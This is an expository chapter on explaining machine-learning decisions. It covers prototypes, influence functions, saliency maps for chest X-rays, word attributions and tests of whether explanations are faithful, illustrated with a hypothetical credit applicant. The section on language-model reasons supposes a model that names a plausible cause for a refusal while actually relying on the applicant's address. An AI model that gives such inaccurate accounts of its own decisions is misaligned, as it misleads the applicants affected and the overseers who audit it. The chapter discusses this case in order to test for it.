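An analyst can choose a few typical cases, called prototypes, in advance and compare each decision with them instead of searching for new neighbours each time. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that prototypes alone rarely convey how varied the data are. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore also selects criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

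The method is named after the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far the prototypes as a group differ from the data:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, z)] + E[k(z, z′)]

Here k is a similarity score, E is an average, x and x′ are random applicants, and z and z′ are random prototypes. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many applicants, and the last penalizes prototypes that resemble one another.

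Suppose k is 1 for two identical files and halves with each fact that differs. If the invented lender adds one prototype at a time, always taking the one that reduces the discrepancy most, it first chooses the file with no problems. The second prototype has only short job tenure, and the third has both a missed payment and high debt. To find criticisms, the lender compares each remaining file's average similarity to all applicants with its average similarity to the three prototypes:

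| File | Similarity to all applicants | Similarity to the prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.450 | 0.417 | +0.033 |
| Missed payment | 0.390 | 0.417 | −0.027 |
| High debt and short job tenure | 0.394 | 0.333 | +0.060 |
| Missed payment and short job tenure | 0.341 | 0.333 | +0.008 |
| All three | 0.289 | 0.292 | −0.003 |

The prototypes represent people with high debt and short job tenure worst, so that file is the first criticism.

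To explain one decision, Carrillo and colleagues suggest taking the closest prototype or criticism and applying its explanation to the new case. The applicant's closest prototype is the person with a missed payment and high debt, whom the lender also refuses. But the criticism is just as close to her, and the lender accepts people with that file. Prototypes and criticisms are selected from the data without using the model, so the selection cannot show which comparison matters for her decision.

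The three prototypes also count equally, although the refused one represents a much smaller group than the other two. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, 2017) extends the method by weighting each prototype by its importance and treats those with the lowest weights as criticisms.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one case had been missing from the training data. Statisticians developed them decades ago, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Retraining the model without each case in turn would give the exact answer, but is usually far too slow. They approximate the change in the loss on a case z_test after removing the training case z:

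change in loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The factor ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the past case, and measures how much that loss changes as the model's weights change. It is largest for cases that the model fits badly. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where the curve is sharp, changing the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other cases, so H⁻¹ makes the influence small. The factor ∇L(z_test) is the same gradient for the case being explained, and n is the number of training cases.

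The loss on z_test depends on the applicant's true outcome, which a lender never learns if it refused the loan. The lender can instead replace the gradient of that loss with the gradient of the applicant's predicted risk. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) similarly scores training cases against the model's own prediction. A positive score means removing the case should lower the model's confidence in that prediction.

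For a worked example, suppose the lender estimates a separate risk for each of the eight possible files. Its records contain 50 borrowers with all three problems, of whom 21 defaulted, which gives the applicant's 42%. The calculation for one of the defaulters, using log-odds, has three parts:

1. The default pulls on the estimate with a strength of 0.42 − 1 = −0.58.
2. The 50 borrowers resist with a strength of 50 × 0.42 × 0.58 = 12.18, so removing the case moves the log-odds by −0.58/12.18 = −0.048.
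3. The applicant's risk changes by 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436 per unit of log-odds, so it falls by about 1.16 percentage points.

Retraining without that borrower gives a risk of 20/49, or 40.8%, a fall of 1.18 points. Removing a borrower who repaid raises the risk by 0.86 points, compared with an estimated 0.84. No single borrower decided the applicant's case. Her corrected risk would fall below 25% only if at least nine of the 21 defaults were recording errors.

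The approximation is worse for groups of removed cases. Adding the estimates for all 21 defaulters predicts that removing them would lower the risk by 24 points, but the risk would fall to zero because nobody left in the group defaulted. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) traces this failure to the first-order approximation, which adds the separate effects and misses interactions among the removed cases.

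The estimate for a single case can also be too small when the model has many parameters relative to its data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found this even in logistic regression. They divide each estimate by 1 − h, where h is the share of the relevant curvature that comes from the case itself. Suppose the lender had only five borrowers like the applicant, two of whom defaulted. The usual method would estimate that removing one defaulter lowers the applicant's predicted risk of default by 12 percentage points, but the true fall is 15, from 40% to 25%. Since h is one fifth, the rescaled estimate is 12/0.8 = 15 points, which matches the true fall.

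### How well the estimates match retraining

Koh and Liang found that influence estimates matched the results of retraining closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits, and well for a small neural network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested larger networks and found that the estimates' accuracy often fell sharply. Accuracy also depended on the test case and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. In one small network, the rank correlation with retraining fell from 0.97 to 0.51 without weight decay.

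Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid most of the approximation by differentiating through the whole training run. The table gives some of the correlations between estimated and actual changes:

| Test | Cases removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, small network, digits | one | 0.86 |
| Basu and colleagues, small network, digits | one | 0.95 |
| Basu and colleagues, ResNet-50 (a deep image network), digits | one | 0.24 |
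| Basu and colleagues, ImageNet photographs | one | below 0.15 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, earlier methods, small photographs | random 1% | 0.25 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, MAGIC, small photographs | random 1% | 0.96 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the last two use rank correlations and remove hundreds of images at a time.

An influence estimate can be useful even when it correlates poorly with the results of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, attribute most of the mismatch to three differences between the two procedures. Retraining may start from new random weights, whereas the estimate stays near the existing ones. The usual calculation also adds a damping term that keeps the weights closer still. And developers often stop training early, so some of the change after retraining comes from the additional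 training. The estimates do closely match the effect of removing a case while keeping the model's predictions near their current values. Bae and colleagues consider this good enough for finding mislabelled cases, but it would be misleading to tell the applicant that her risk "would have been" lower without a certain borrower.

Randomness is a further problem when only one case is removed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that models retrained without different single cases gave noisy and very similar outputs, so the correlation was close to zero until the researchers averaged over many retrainings. MAGIC deals with this by fixing the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. It therefore describes the particular model that made the decision, which is the one a decision subject would want to know about.

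Calculating influence exactly takes roughly as much computation as another training run for every prediction explained. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share this computation among many predictions. Their SPELL method explained 500 image predictions with 100 backward passes through training and reached a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for the exact calculation, which used 500 passes. A firm could reserve the exact method for a few contested decisions.

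The influence formula needs smooth derivatives, which credit models built from boosted trees lack because their predictions change in jumps. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) cites work that adapts influence estimators to these trees. Many tabular models also train quickly enough to check influence by retraining. A lender whose model trains in a minute can use a rough estimate to shortlist a hundred past cases, then take under two hours to retrain without each one in turn.

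### Finding bad records and checking like cases

Influence functions are most clearly useful to developers. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been, and the model then misjudged many children in the test data. The cause was not clear from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they used influence functions to examine the prediction for one misjudged child, they found that the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

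Influence scores can also help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a person checking the labels, starting with the emails that had the most influence on the filter's predictions for those same emails. This repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails the filter fit worst or choosing at random. A lender could use the same ranking to decide which recorded defaults to verify.

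Past cases appeal to a clinician because she may know things the model does not. If the software shows five similar patients who deteriorated, she can read their notes and may find that four had an infection her patient does not have. She should also see similar patients who recovered, because seeing only bad outcomes could alarm her about almost any patient. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues reported that prototypes and criticisms helped people understand data, but this does not establish that clinicians would make better decisions with them.

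Similar cases can also help an auditor check whether an institution treats similar people similarly. A fixed model gives identical files identical scores, so any difference in their outcomes must come from something other than the model. A loan officer may have overridden one score and not the other, or the lender may have changed its cut-off. When two files are nearly identical, the auditor can ask whether the remaining difference justifies treating them differently. The auditor cannot settle that question with the distance measure, and if the measure includes postcode, the auditor may never compare applicants from different neighbourhoods.

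### The privacy of the people shown

An insurer that explains a decision by citing Claire's accident tells a stranger about it without her consent. Removing her name may not protect her, because a few ordinary facts can identify someone. Fifteen yes-or-no facts allow 32,768 combinations, so many of a lender's 10,000 past borrowers may have a unique combination, and a former colleague might recognize one of them.

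Influential cases and criticisms carry more of this risk than prototypes. The influence formula gives higher scores to cases the model fits badly, and criticisms are chosen for being atypical, so both tend to expose unusual people. The four children in the hospital data are an extreme example.

Giving totals for large enough groups protects people's privacy better than showing individual records. Carrillo and colleagues note that a prototype can combine several cases instead of describing a real person. This also protects privacy, but a composite has no outcome of its own and cannot serve as a precedent. Staff who already have access to the records can see real cases under the usual confidentiality rules. If the applicant demands real cases under European law, the lender can put the conflict to the data protection authority or the court, as the Court of Justice required in Dun & Bradstreet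 Austria.

### Why a resemblance is not a reason

As the first section noted, an example like Claire does not show which of its features mattered to the decision. A judge who follows a precedent has to state what makes the two cases legally alike, but a nearest-neighbour explanation leaves the applicant to work out the relevant similarity herself, and she may settle on the first one she notices. Telling her that she resembles people who defaulted would also hardly satisfy the US requirement to give specific reasons.

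Influence scores do not establish which characteristic of a past case affected the decision. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical feature or fact. They then checked whether influence estimates pointed to those sentences when a prediction depended on that feature or fact. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the feature or fact. Similarly, a past borrower may be influential because of a characteristic that merely accompanies the one the lender has in mind.

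A moral objection, close to the one Loomis raised about his sentence, is that the applicant did not cause the other borrowers' defaults. But every statistical prediction relies on other people's outcomes. Past cases show her this evidence, while a list of points for her own missed payment and debt does not. If she learns that 29 of the 50 borrowers most like her repaid, she has a better argument for asking a person to look at her file again than if she learns only that her missed payment counted for 17.5 points.

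## Explaining neural networks that judge images and text

A chest X-ray has many thousands of pixels, and a single pixel means almost nothing, unlike each of the three inputs in the applicant's file. Most explanations of image models therefore colour the picture to show which areas affected the output, producing a saliency map or heat map. The common methods use the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Carrillo and colleagues class these methods as model-specific, so an auditor who can only submit images and read the scores has to use something like LIME, which, for images, hides patches of the picture instead of changing facts in a file.

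### The slope at one point and along a path

Gradient saliency colours each pixel by the slope of the output at that pixel's current value. If the three facts in the small credit model are treated as continuous, so that M can take any value between 0 and 1, the slope for the missed payment is 10 + 15D, the slope for high debt is 8 + 15M, and the slope for short job tenure is 4. For the applicant, the slopes are 25, 23 and 4. These equal the drops from changing one fact at a time, so they also count the joint points twice.

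Slopes can also miss an effect completely. Suppose the lender capped every risk at 40%. Small changes to the applicant's file would leave her at the cap, so all three slopes would be zero. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this problem gradient saturation and list integrated gradients among the methods that address it. The formula is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

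Here f is the model, x is the case, and x̄ is a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the case contains. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The method averages each input's slope along the straight line between the two, then multiplies it by the distance that input travels. With a baseline of no problems, the slopes change like this:

| Position on the line (α) | Missed payment | High debt | Short job tenure |
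|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no problems) | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 4 |
| 1 (the applicant) | 25 | 23 | 4 |
| Average over the line | 17.5 | 15.5 | 4 |

The averages add up to 37, the whole difference between the applicant and the baseline. Along the line, the missed payment and the debt grow together, so each gets half of the 15 joint points instead of all 15. With the cap at 40%, integrated gradients would still give 16.5, 14.6 and 3.8 points, because the slopes are zero only on the last 4% of the line.

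These numbers match the Shapley values for the same reference, but the two methods do not always agree. Suppose the joint term were 15M²D instead of 15MD. Every real applicant would get the same risk, since M is always 0 or 1, and the Shapley values would not change. Integrated gradients would give the missed payment 20 points and the debt 13, and the slopes at the applicant's file would be 40 and 23. These differences come only from how the model treats values of M between 0 and 1, which no applicant can have. Gradient methods suit images better because a pixel can be half as bright, although a half-faded X-ray is still unlike anything a hospital would send to the network.

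### What the baseline does in an image

It is much harder to say what an X-ray looks like without its contents than what a loan file looks like without problems. A common baseline is a completely black image, which makes the factor (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) zero for every pixel that is already black. Those pixels get no credit, however the network uses them. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and a pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, so a black baseline gives little credit to the area that a radiologist would examine. A white baseline would give little credit to bones, which look bright.

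Averaging over many real reference images avoids favouring one shade. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) did this for one of their methods, using 50 random chest X-rays. The resulting map explains why an X-ray's score differs from those of typical X-rays.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. An image network of the usual kind turns the picture into a stack of small grids, called channels, each of which records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. In one of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained, an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels ends up as 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 cells. To explain the score for one finding, the software takes these steps:

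1. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell.
2. It averages the gradient over each channel, which gives the channel a weight.
3. At each position, it multiplies every channel's value by that channel's weight and adds up the results.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero and stretches the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose a network has only two channels, with weights of 2 and −1. A position where the channels' values are 3 and 1 gets a total of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and appears hot on the map. Where the values are 1 and 4, the total is −2 and the map shows nothing, even though the negative total counts as evidence against the disease. Each cell in the larger network covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can't trace the outline of a small nodule.

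Chapagai and colleagues point out that in many networks, the sum of the step 3 totals over the whole image is proportional to the score minus a constant. In these networks, the map shows where the evidence is in the image, but it cannot be used to check the score independently because both come from the same numbers.

### Maps that barely changed when the weights were scrambled

In 2018, many researchers judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues instead tested the maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map for a photograph of a bird should look quite different from the trained network's.

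Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers they scrambled, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

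The bird remained visible in the integrated gradients map after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, largely because the formula multiplies the gradients by the image. But the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once. A doctor who sees only the brightness of each area would miss that change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* depends on the data and the task. Its experiments used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this version. Passing also does not guarantee that a method's maps are useful. In Chapagai and colleagues' 2026 study, the maps for both networks passed, with almost no correlation between the maps before and after scrambling, but they were of little use for finding the networks'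 mistakes.

### Heat maps on chest X-rays

The study that introduced CheXlocalize, a public set of annotated chest X-rays, compared seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the image one at a time. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test images, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. The study measured how much each heatmap overlapped the outlines, as well as the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the hottest pixel fell inside the outline.

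Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average overlap was 24% lower than the benchmark radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hit rate. Maps did worst on small or irregular findings. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists' overlap on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation. An accurate network could still have a poor map. For implanted or inserted devices such as pacemakers and tubes, the AUROC was 0.969, but the hottest pixel lay on the device only about 36% of the time.

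These figures do not show whether the network or the map was wrong. The network may have relied on something outside the outline, in which case an accurate map should highlight it. Or the network may have used the right area, and the method produced an inaccurate map. A hospital that rejects a network because its maps look wrong could be rejecting a sound one.

Chapagai and colleagues tested for a warning that a particular result is probably wrong, which is closer to what a hospital needs. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. On the Stanford images with a radiologist benchmark, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for one network and 0.381 for the other, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

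For each map, they calculated how concentrated the heat was on the chest, compared with an even spread over the image. Adding this measure to an error detector that used the network's confidence improved the detector's AUROC by no more than 0.011 at any hospital. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting flags by map in the same way slightly increased the share that were false. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between hospitals.

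This is probably because a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks as plausible as the map for a correct result. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of each map and did not study how radiologists would use the maps. Their results still give a hospital good reason to use its labelled cases to adjust cut-offs. One network's detection rate for edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42% at the training hospital to under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked patients fairly well.

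Other recent results differ. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the maps, but they always read each scan without the map first, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the scan twice. Newer types of model can do worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audited medical vision-language models, which take images and text, by checking whether their heat maps matched marked areas better than shifted or random boxes, whether the maps agreed with radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the hot areas changed the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one check, while the ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

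An alternative is to build the location into the model. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that classifies each patch of a chest X-ray separately and combines the results, so each patch's contribution is part of the calculation. Its average AUROC over 14 findings was 0.902, compared with 0.911 for a standard network. No patch contains the whole chest, which could be a drawback for a finding such as an enlarged heart, where radiologists compare the heart's width with the chest's.

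### Where, but not what or why

Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a heat map does not show which feature of the highlighted region influenced the network's decision. Suppose a network labels an image as showing an enlarged heart, and the map highlights the heart. The network may have responded to the heart's size or to a pacemaker, which is common in people with heart disease. The map could look the same in either case.

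An explanation map that overlaps well with a tumour doesn't prove that the network relied on the tumour. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans on which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. A network trained on those scans might use both the tumour and the rest of the image. A map that concentrates on the tumour would then hide the network's reliance on the rest of the image, a signal that won't work at another hospital.

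To find out whether a property mattered, a developer has to change it and run the network again, for example by removing the pacemaker from the image and leaving the heart as it was. The edited image must look real, because a crude grey patch may change the score just by looking strange. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested seven kinds of map on breast MRI and showed that the choice of edit may also affect how the maps rank, a problem the next section discusses.

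### Attributions for words

The same methods work on text. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) explains that LIME and SHAP change or remove words, while gradient methods compute slopes. Since a network represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, the software has to combine many slopes into one number per word.

Words depend on one another even more than a missed payment and high debt do. In the note "she has never missed a payment", deleting "never" reverses the meaning. Deleting "missed" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so the model's output may be a poor guide to how it judges real notes. If the lender then highlights "missed" as important, the applicant may think the model counted a missed payment against her. Highlighting whole phrases would help, but someone has to decide where each phrase begins and ends.

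In a small study, Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who worked on explaining text models, 11 of whom (73%) reported low satisfaction with the methods they had. The computation required also gives firms a reason to look for alternatives. LIME or SHAP can need 100 to 1,000 runs of a large language model to explain one classification, according to Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, whereas asking the model for its reasons takes one run.

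### Reasons that a language model writes for its own decision

A lender could give the applicant's file to a language model and ask for a decision and a reason. The model might reject her application and give her short job tenure as the reason. It generates the reason one piece at a time, the same way it generates the decision, so the reason is not a record of the computation that led to the rejection. A reason written after the decision cannot have influenced it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that text does feed into the decision, but so does the whole file, including facts the reasoning doesn't mention.

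Tan and colleagues, who work at American Express, measured how much the words that a model names really matter. They had GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B classify 100 reviews from each of three collections as positive or negative and name the most important words. They then masked those words and told the model to fill the gaps so that the review's sentiment reversed. Finally, the model classified the new review. The table shows how often GPT-4o's classification flipped when the researchers asked for the words directly, and when they first had the model write a minimally changed review with the opposite sentiment and compare the two:

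| Reviews | Average length (words) | Words named | Flipped, asked directly (%) | Flipped, after comparing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 11 | 3 | 93 | 93 |
| Sentences about films | 18 | 3 | 81 | 83 |
| Full film reviews | 213 | 3 | 44 | 46 |
| Full film reviews | 213 | 5 | 68 | 70 |

Writing the altered review first helped a little, though a difference of two reviews in a hundred could easily be chance. The results show more clearly that changing the named words works well in short reviews and much less well in long ones, where other words convey the same message.

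Even the high figures are weak evidence that the model relied on those words. It chose the replacements itself and had been told which result the researchers wanted, so it could have put "terrible" into almost any gap. The experiment had no comparison with randomly chosen words, and three words make up more than a quarter of the average Amazon review. Sentiment is also an easy subject, because anyone can guess that "awful" matters in a bad review. A model that judges loan files could give a reason that people expect, such as short job tenure, while responding to the applicant's address. Both models are old, but a newer model's fluent reasons would need the same kind of check.

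The lender can check the stated reason by changing only the job tenure on the file and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. If neither the decision nor the estimated risk changes, the reason is probably false. If only the risk changes, tenure had some effect but not enough to change the decision. Until the lender has run this check, it cannot be sure that the model's stated reason would meet the accuracy requirement in American credit law.

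### Using a language model only to write the letter

A different arrangement keeps the credit model and the attribution method, and uses a language model only to turn the numbers into sentences. The letter then has whatever faults the attributions have, and the language model can add its own. Suppose it receives the applicant's values of 17.5, 15.5 and 4, computed against someone with no problems. It could write any of these sentences:

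| Sentence in the letter | Error |
|---|---|
| "Your debt added 17.5 points and your missed payment 15.5." | The numbers are the wrong way round. |
| "Your missed payment made you 17.5 points riskier than our average customer." | The comparison was with someone who has no problems. |
| "Without the debt, your risk would have been 26.5%, so we would still have refused you." | Her risk would have been 19%, and the lender would have accepted her. |
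| "You missed a payment because your debts were too high." | Nobody computed what caused the missed payment. |

The third error is the most harmful because it discourages her from doing the one thing that would have worked. It is also easy to make, since subtracting 15.5 from 42 looks reasonable to anyone who does not know how the joint points were divided.

The lender can catch such errors because it has the original numbers and can run the credit model again. When a language model gives a reason for its own decision, there is no list to check that reason against. Software can confirm that every figure in the letter matches its source, but it usually takes a person to spot a wrong comparison or an invented cause. With only three possible reasons, the hypothetical lender would do better to write the sentences once, have a lawyer approve them, and let ordinary software fill in the figures.

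## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

An explanation can look reasonable and still misdescribe the model. This matters in credit because American refusal notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out. They cannot do so if a lender may name a harmless factor after refusing someone because of a protected characteristic.

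Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 23.5% had either not tested whether explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge was also common, reported by 44.1%, but this tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. If a model relies on something foolish, a faithful explanation should look wrong to an expert.

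### Removing inputs and putting them back

A deletion test resets the applicant's facts to reference values one at a time, starting with the largest attribution, and records the risk after each step. If the ranking is good, the risk falls quickly. An insertion test starts from the reference and adds her facts in the same order, so the risk should rise quickly. Testers usually summarize each curve by the area under it. With a reference of no problems, the small credit model gives these curves:

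| Ranking | Risk during deletion (%) | Risk during insertion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt, short tenure | 42, 17, 9, 5 | 5, 15, 38, 42 |
| High debt, missed payment, short tenure | 42, 19, 9, 5 | 5, 13, 38, 42 |
| Short tenure, missed payment, high debt | 42, 38, 13, 5 | 5, 9, 19, 42 |

Both tests show that the third ranking is bad. But they check only the order of the inputs, so attributions of 17.5, 15.5 and 4 score the same as 25, 23 and 4. The result also depends on the reference. If the tester resets the facts to those of someone whose only problem is a missed payment, the first step of the first ranking changes nothing, and the ranking that starts with debt scores best. The test then penalizes an explanation for using a different reference, even though that is not an error.

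Deleting inputs can also create records that don't describe any real person. The remove-and-retrain test avoids this problem. As described in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), the developer removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, retrains the model, and compares it with the original. A large loss of accuracy counts in favour of the explanation.

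The drawback is that the new model may work differently from the old one. Suppose each retrained credit model predicts the average risk of applicants who share the remaining facts:

| Input removed | Fall in her risk, same model | Fall in her risk, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 25 | 12.5 |
| High debt | 23 | 5.75 |
| Short job tenure | 4 | 2.4 |

Removing the debt now makes little difference, because most people who have missed a payment also have high debt, and the retrained model gives the missed payment most of the debt's weight. If the file contained an exact copy of the missed payment, removing the original and retraining would change nothing, however heavily the old model relied on it. The test therefore measures how hard an input is to replace. Krishna and colleagues add that people who need an explanation often have no access to the model, so they cannot retrain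 it.

### Testing on models with known reasons

A developer can also build a model whose workings are known and check whether an explanation method recovers them, as we did with the small credit model. This test catches clear mistakes, such as attributing part of a decision to an input that the model ignores. It cannot show how to divide the joint points. A method that passes on a simple model may also fail on a complex one, where nobody knows the right answer.

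An explanation can be faithful to the model and still account for a wrong prediction. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares a boosted-tree model with the true log-odds of default, which were known in this test. The model ranked people almost as well as the true log-odds did (AUROC of 0.863 to 0.869 against 0.865 to 0.870), but its typical error for refused applicants was 0.23 to 0.30 in log-odds. For someone with a true risk of 42%, an error of 0.3 produces a prediction of about 35% or 49%.

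### Changing the case slightly, or predicting other cases

A stability test makes small changes to the case and recomputes the explanation. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation locally stable if, for any two cases within a distance r of the applicant, the explanations differ by at most δ times the distance between the cases. A method that always answers "missed payment" passes this test, but a faithful explanation has to change where the model changes. For example, if the applicant had no debt, her missed payment would get 10 points instead of 17.5, because the joint points would disappear.

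Another test is whether a person or a program can use the explanation to predict the model's output for new cases. Suppose a program treats the applicant's attributions as scorecard points and adds them to the reference risk of 5%. For applicants with both a missed payment and short job tenure, it predicts a risk of 26.5% and therefore a refusal, but the model's output is 19%. It predicts the decision correctly for all other applicants, who make up 98% of the total.

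That score is less impressive given that predicting acceptance for everybody would be right 85% of the time. It also depends on which new cases are chosen. Among the three files that differ from hers by one fact, the program is right about only two. Simulated users also apply an explanation more consistently than real people do. The next section covers whether such scores predict how useful an explanation is to real people.

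### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They typically compared the order and direction of the top five to ten inputs. All but one thought the numbers themselves were not comparable between methods.

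The researchers turned these habits into six measures of agreement between two explanations:

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The share of the top k inputs that are on both lists |
| Rank agreement | The share that are on both lists in the same position |
| Sign agreement | The share that are on both lists with the same direction |
| Signed rank agreement | The share with the same position and direction |
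| Rank correlation | How similarly the explanations order a chosen set of inputs |
| Pairwise rank agreement | The share of pairs from that set that both explanations put in the same order |

The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input values, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. The data covered 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles, and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to large neural networks.

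For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loans, which have 20 inputs instead of seven. On the news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored patches of the image, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored pixels.

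The researchers then showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it disagreed with another method, and gradients multiplied by inputs 7.0% of the time. They often gave reasons that don't involve checking the explanation against the model. In 33% of cases they cited the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, in 32% that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

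Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two used other measures such as faithfulness scores. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but that is only 12 of 14 people.

### Errors and different questions

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until further samples hardly changed the results, so random noise can explain little of it. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by inputs agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure only slopes, while the other two methods also account for each input's size or its distance from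 a baseline.

Suppose an accepted applicant has a risk of 13% and her only problem is high debt. Her slopes are 25 for a missed payment, 8 for the debt and 4 for short job tenure. Her attributions for the same inputs, measured against someone with no problems, are 0, 8 and 0. The missed payment has the largest slope, but the debt has the largest attribution. Both results are correct, because the slopes show what would raise her risk most and the attributions show why it is 13% instead of 5%.

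If two methods should compute the same quantity with the same reference, any difference means that at least one is wrong. For example, the fast network named the same main reason as KernelSHAP only about 90% of the time. A lender can resolve such a conflict with more samples or an exact calculation. If the methods compute different quantities, as two runs of LIME with different kernel widths do, more computation won't make them agree, and someone has to decide which question the applicant is asking.

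*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This may make the model easier to explain, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can share a fault. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP can both test a model on descriptions of people who could not exist.

### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

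Raising an input with a positive attribution can lower the output, as the section on Shapley values showed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for many kinds of model, using attributions to predict how changing an input will affect the output can be no better than guessing.

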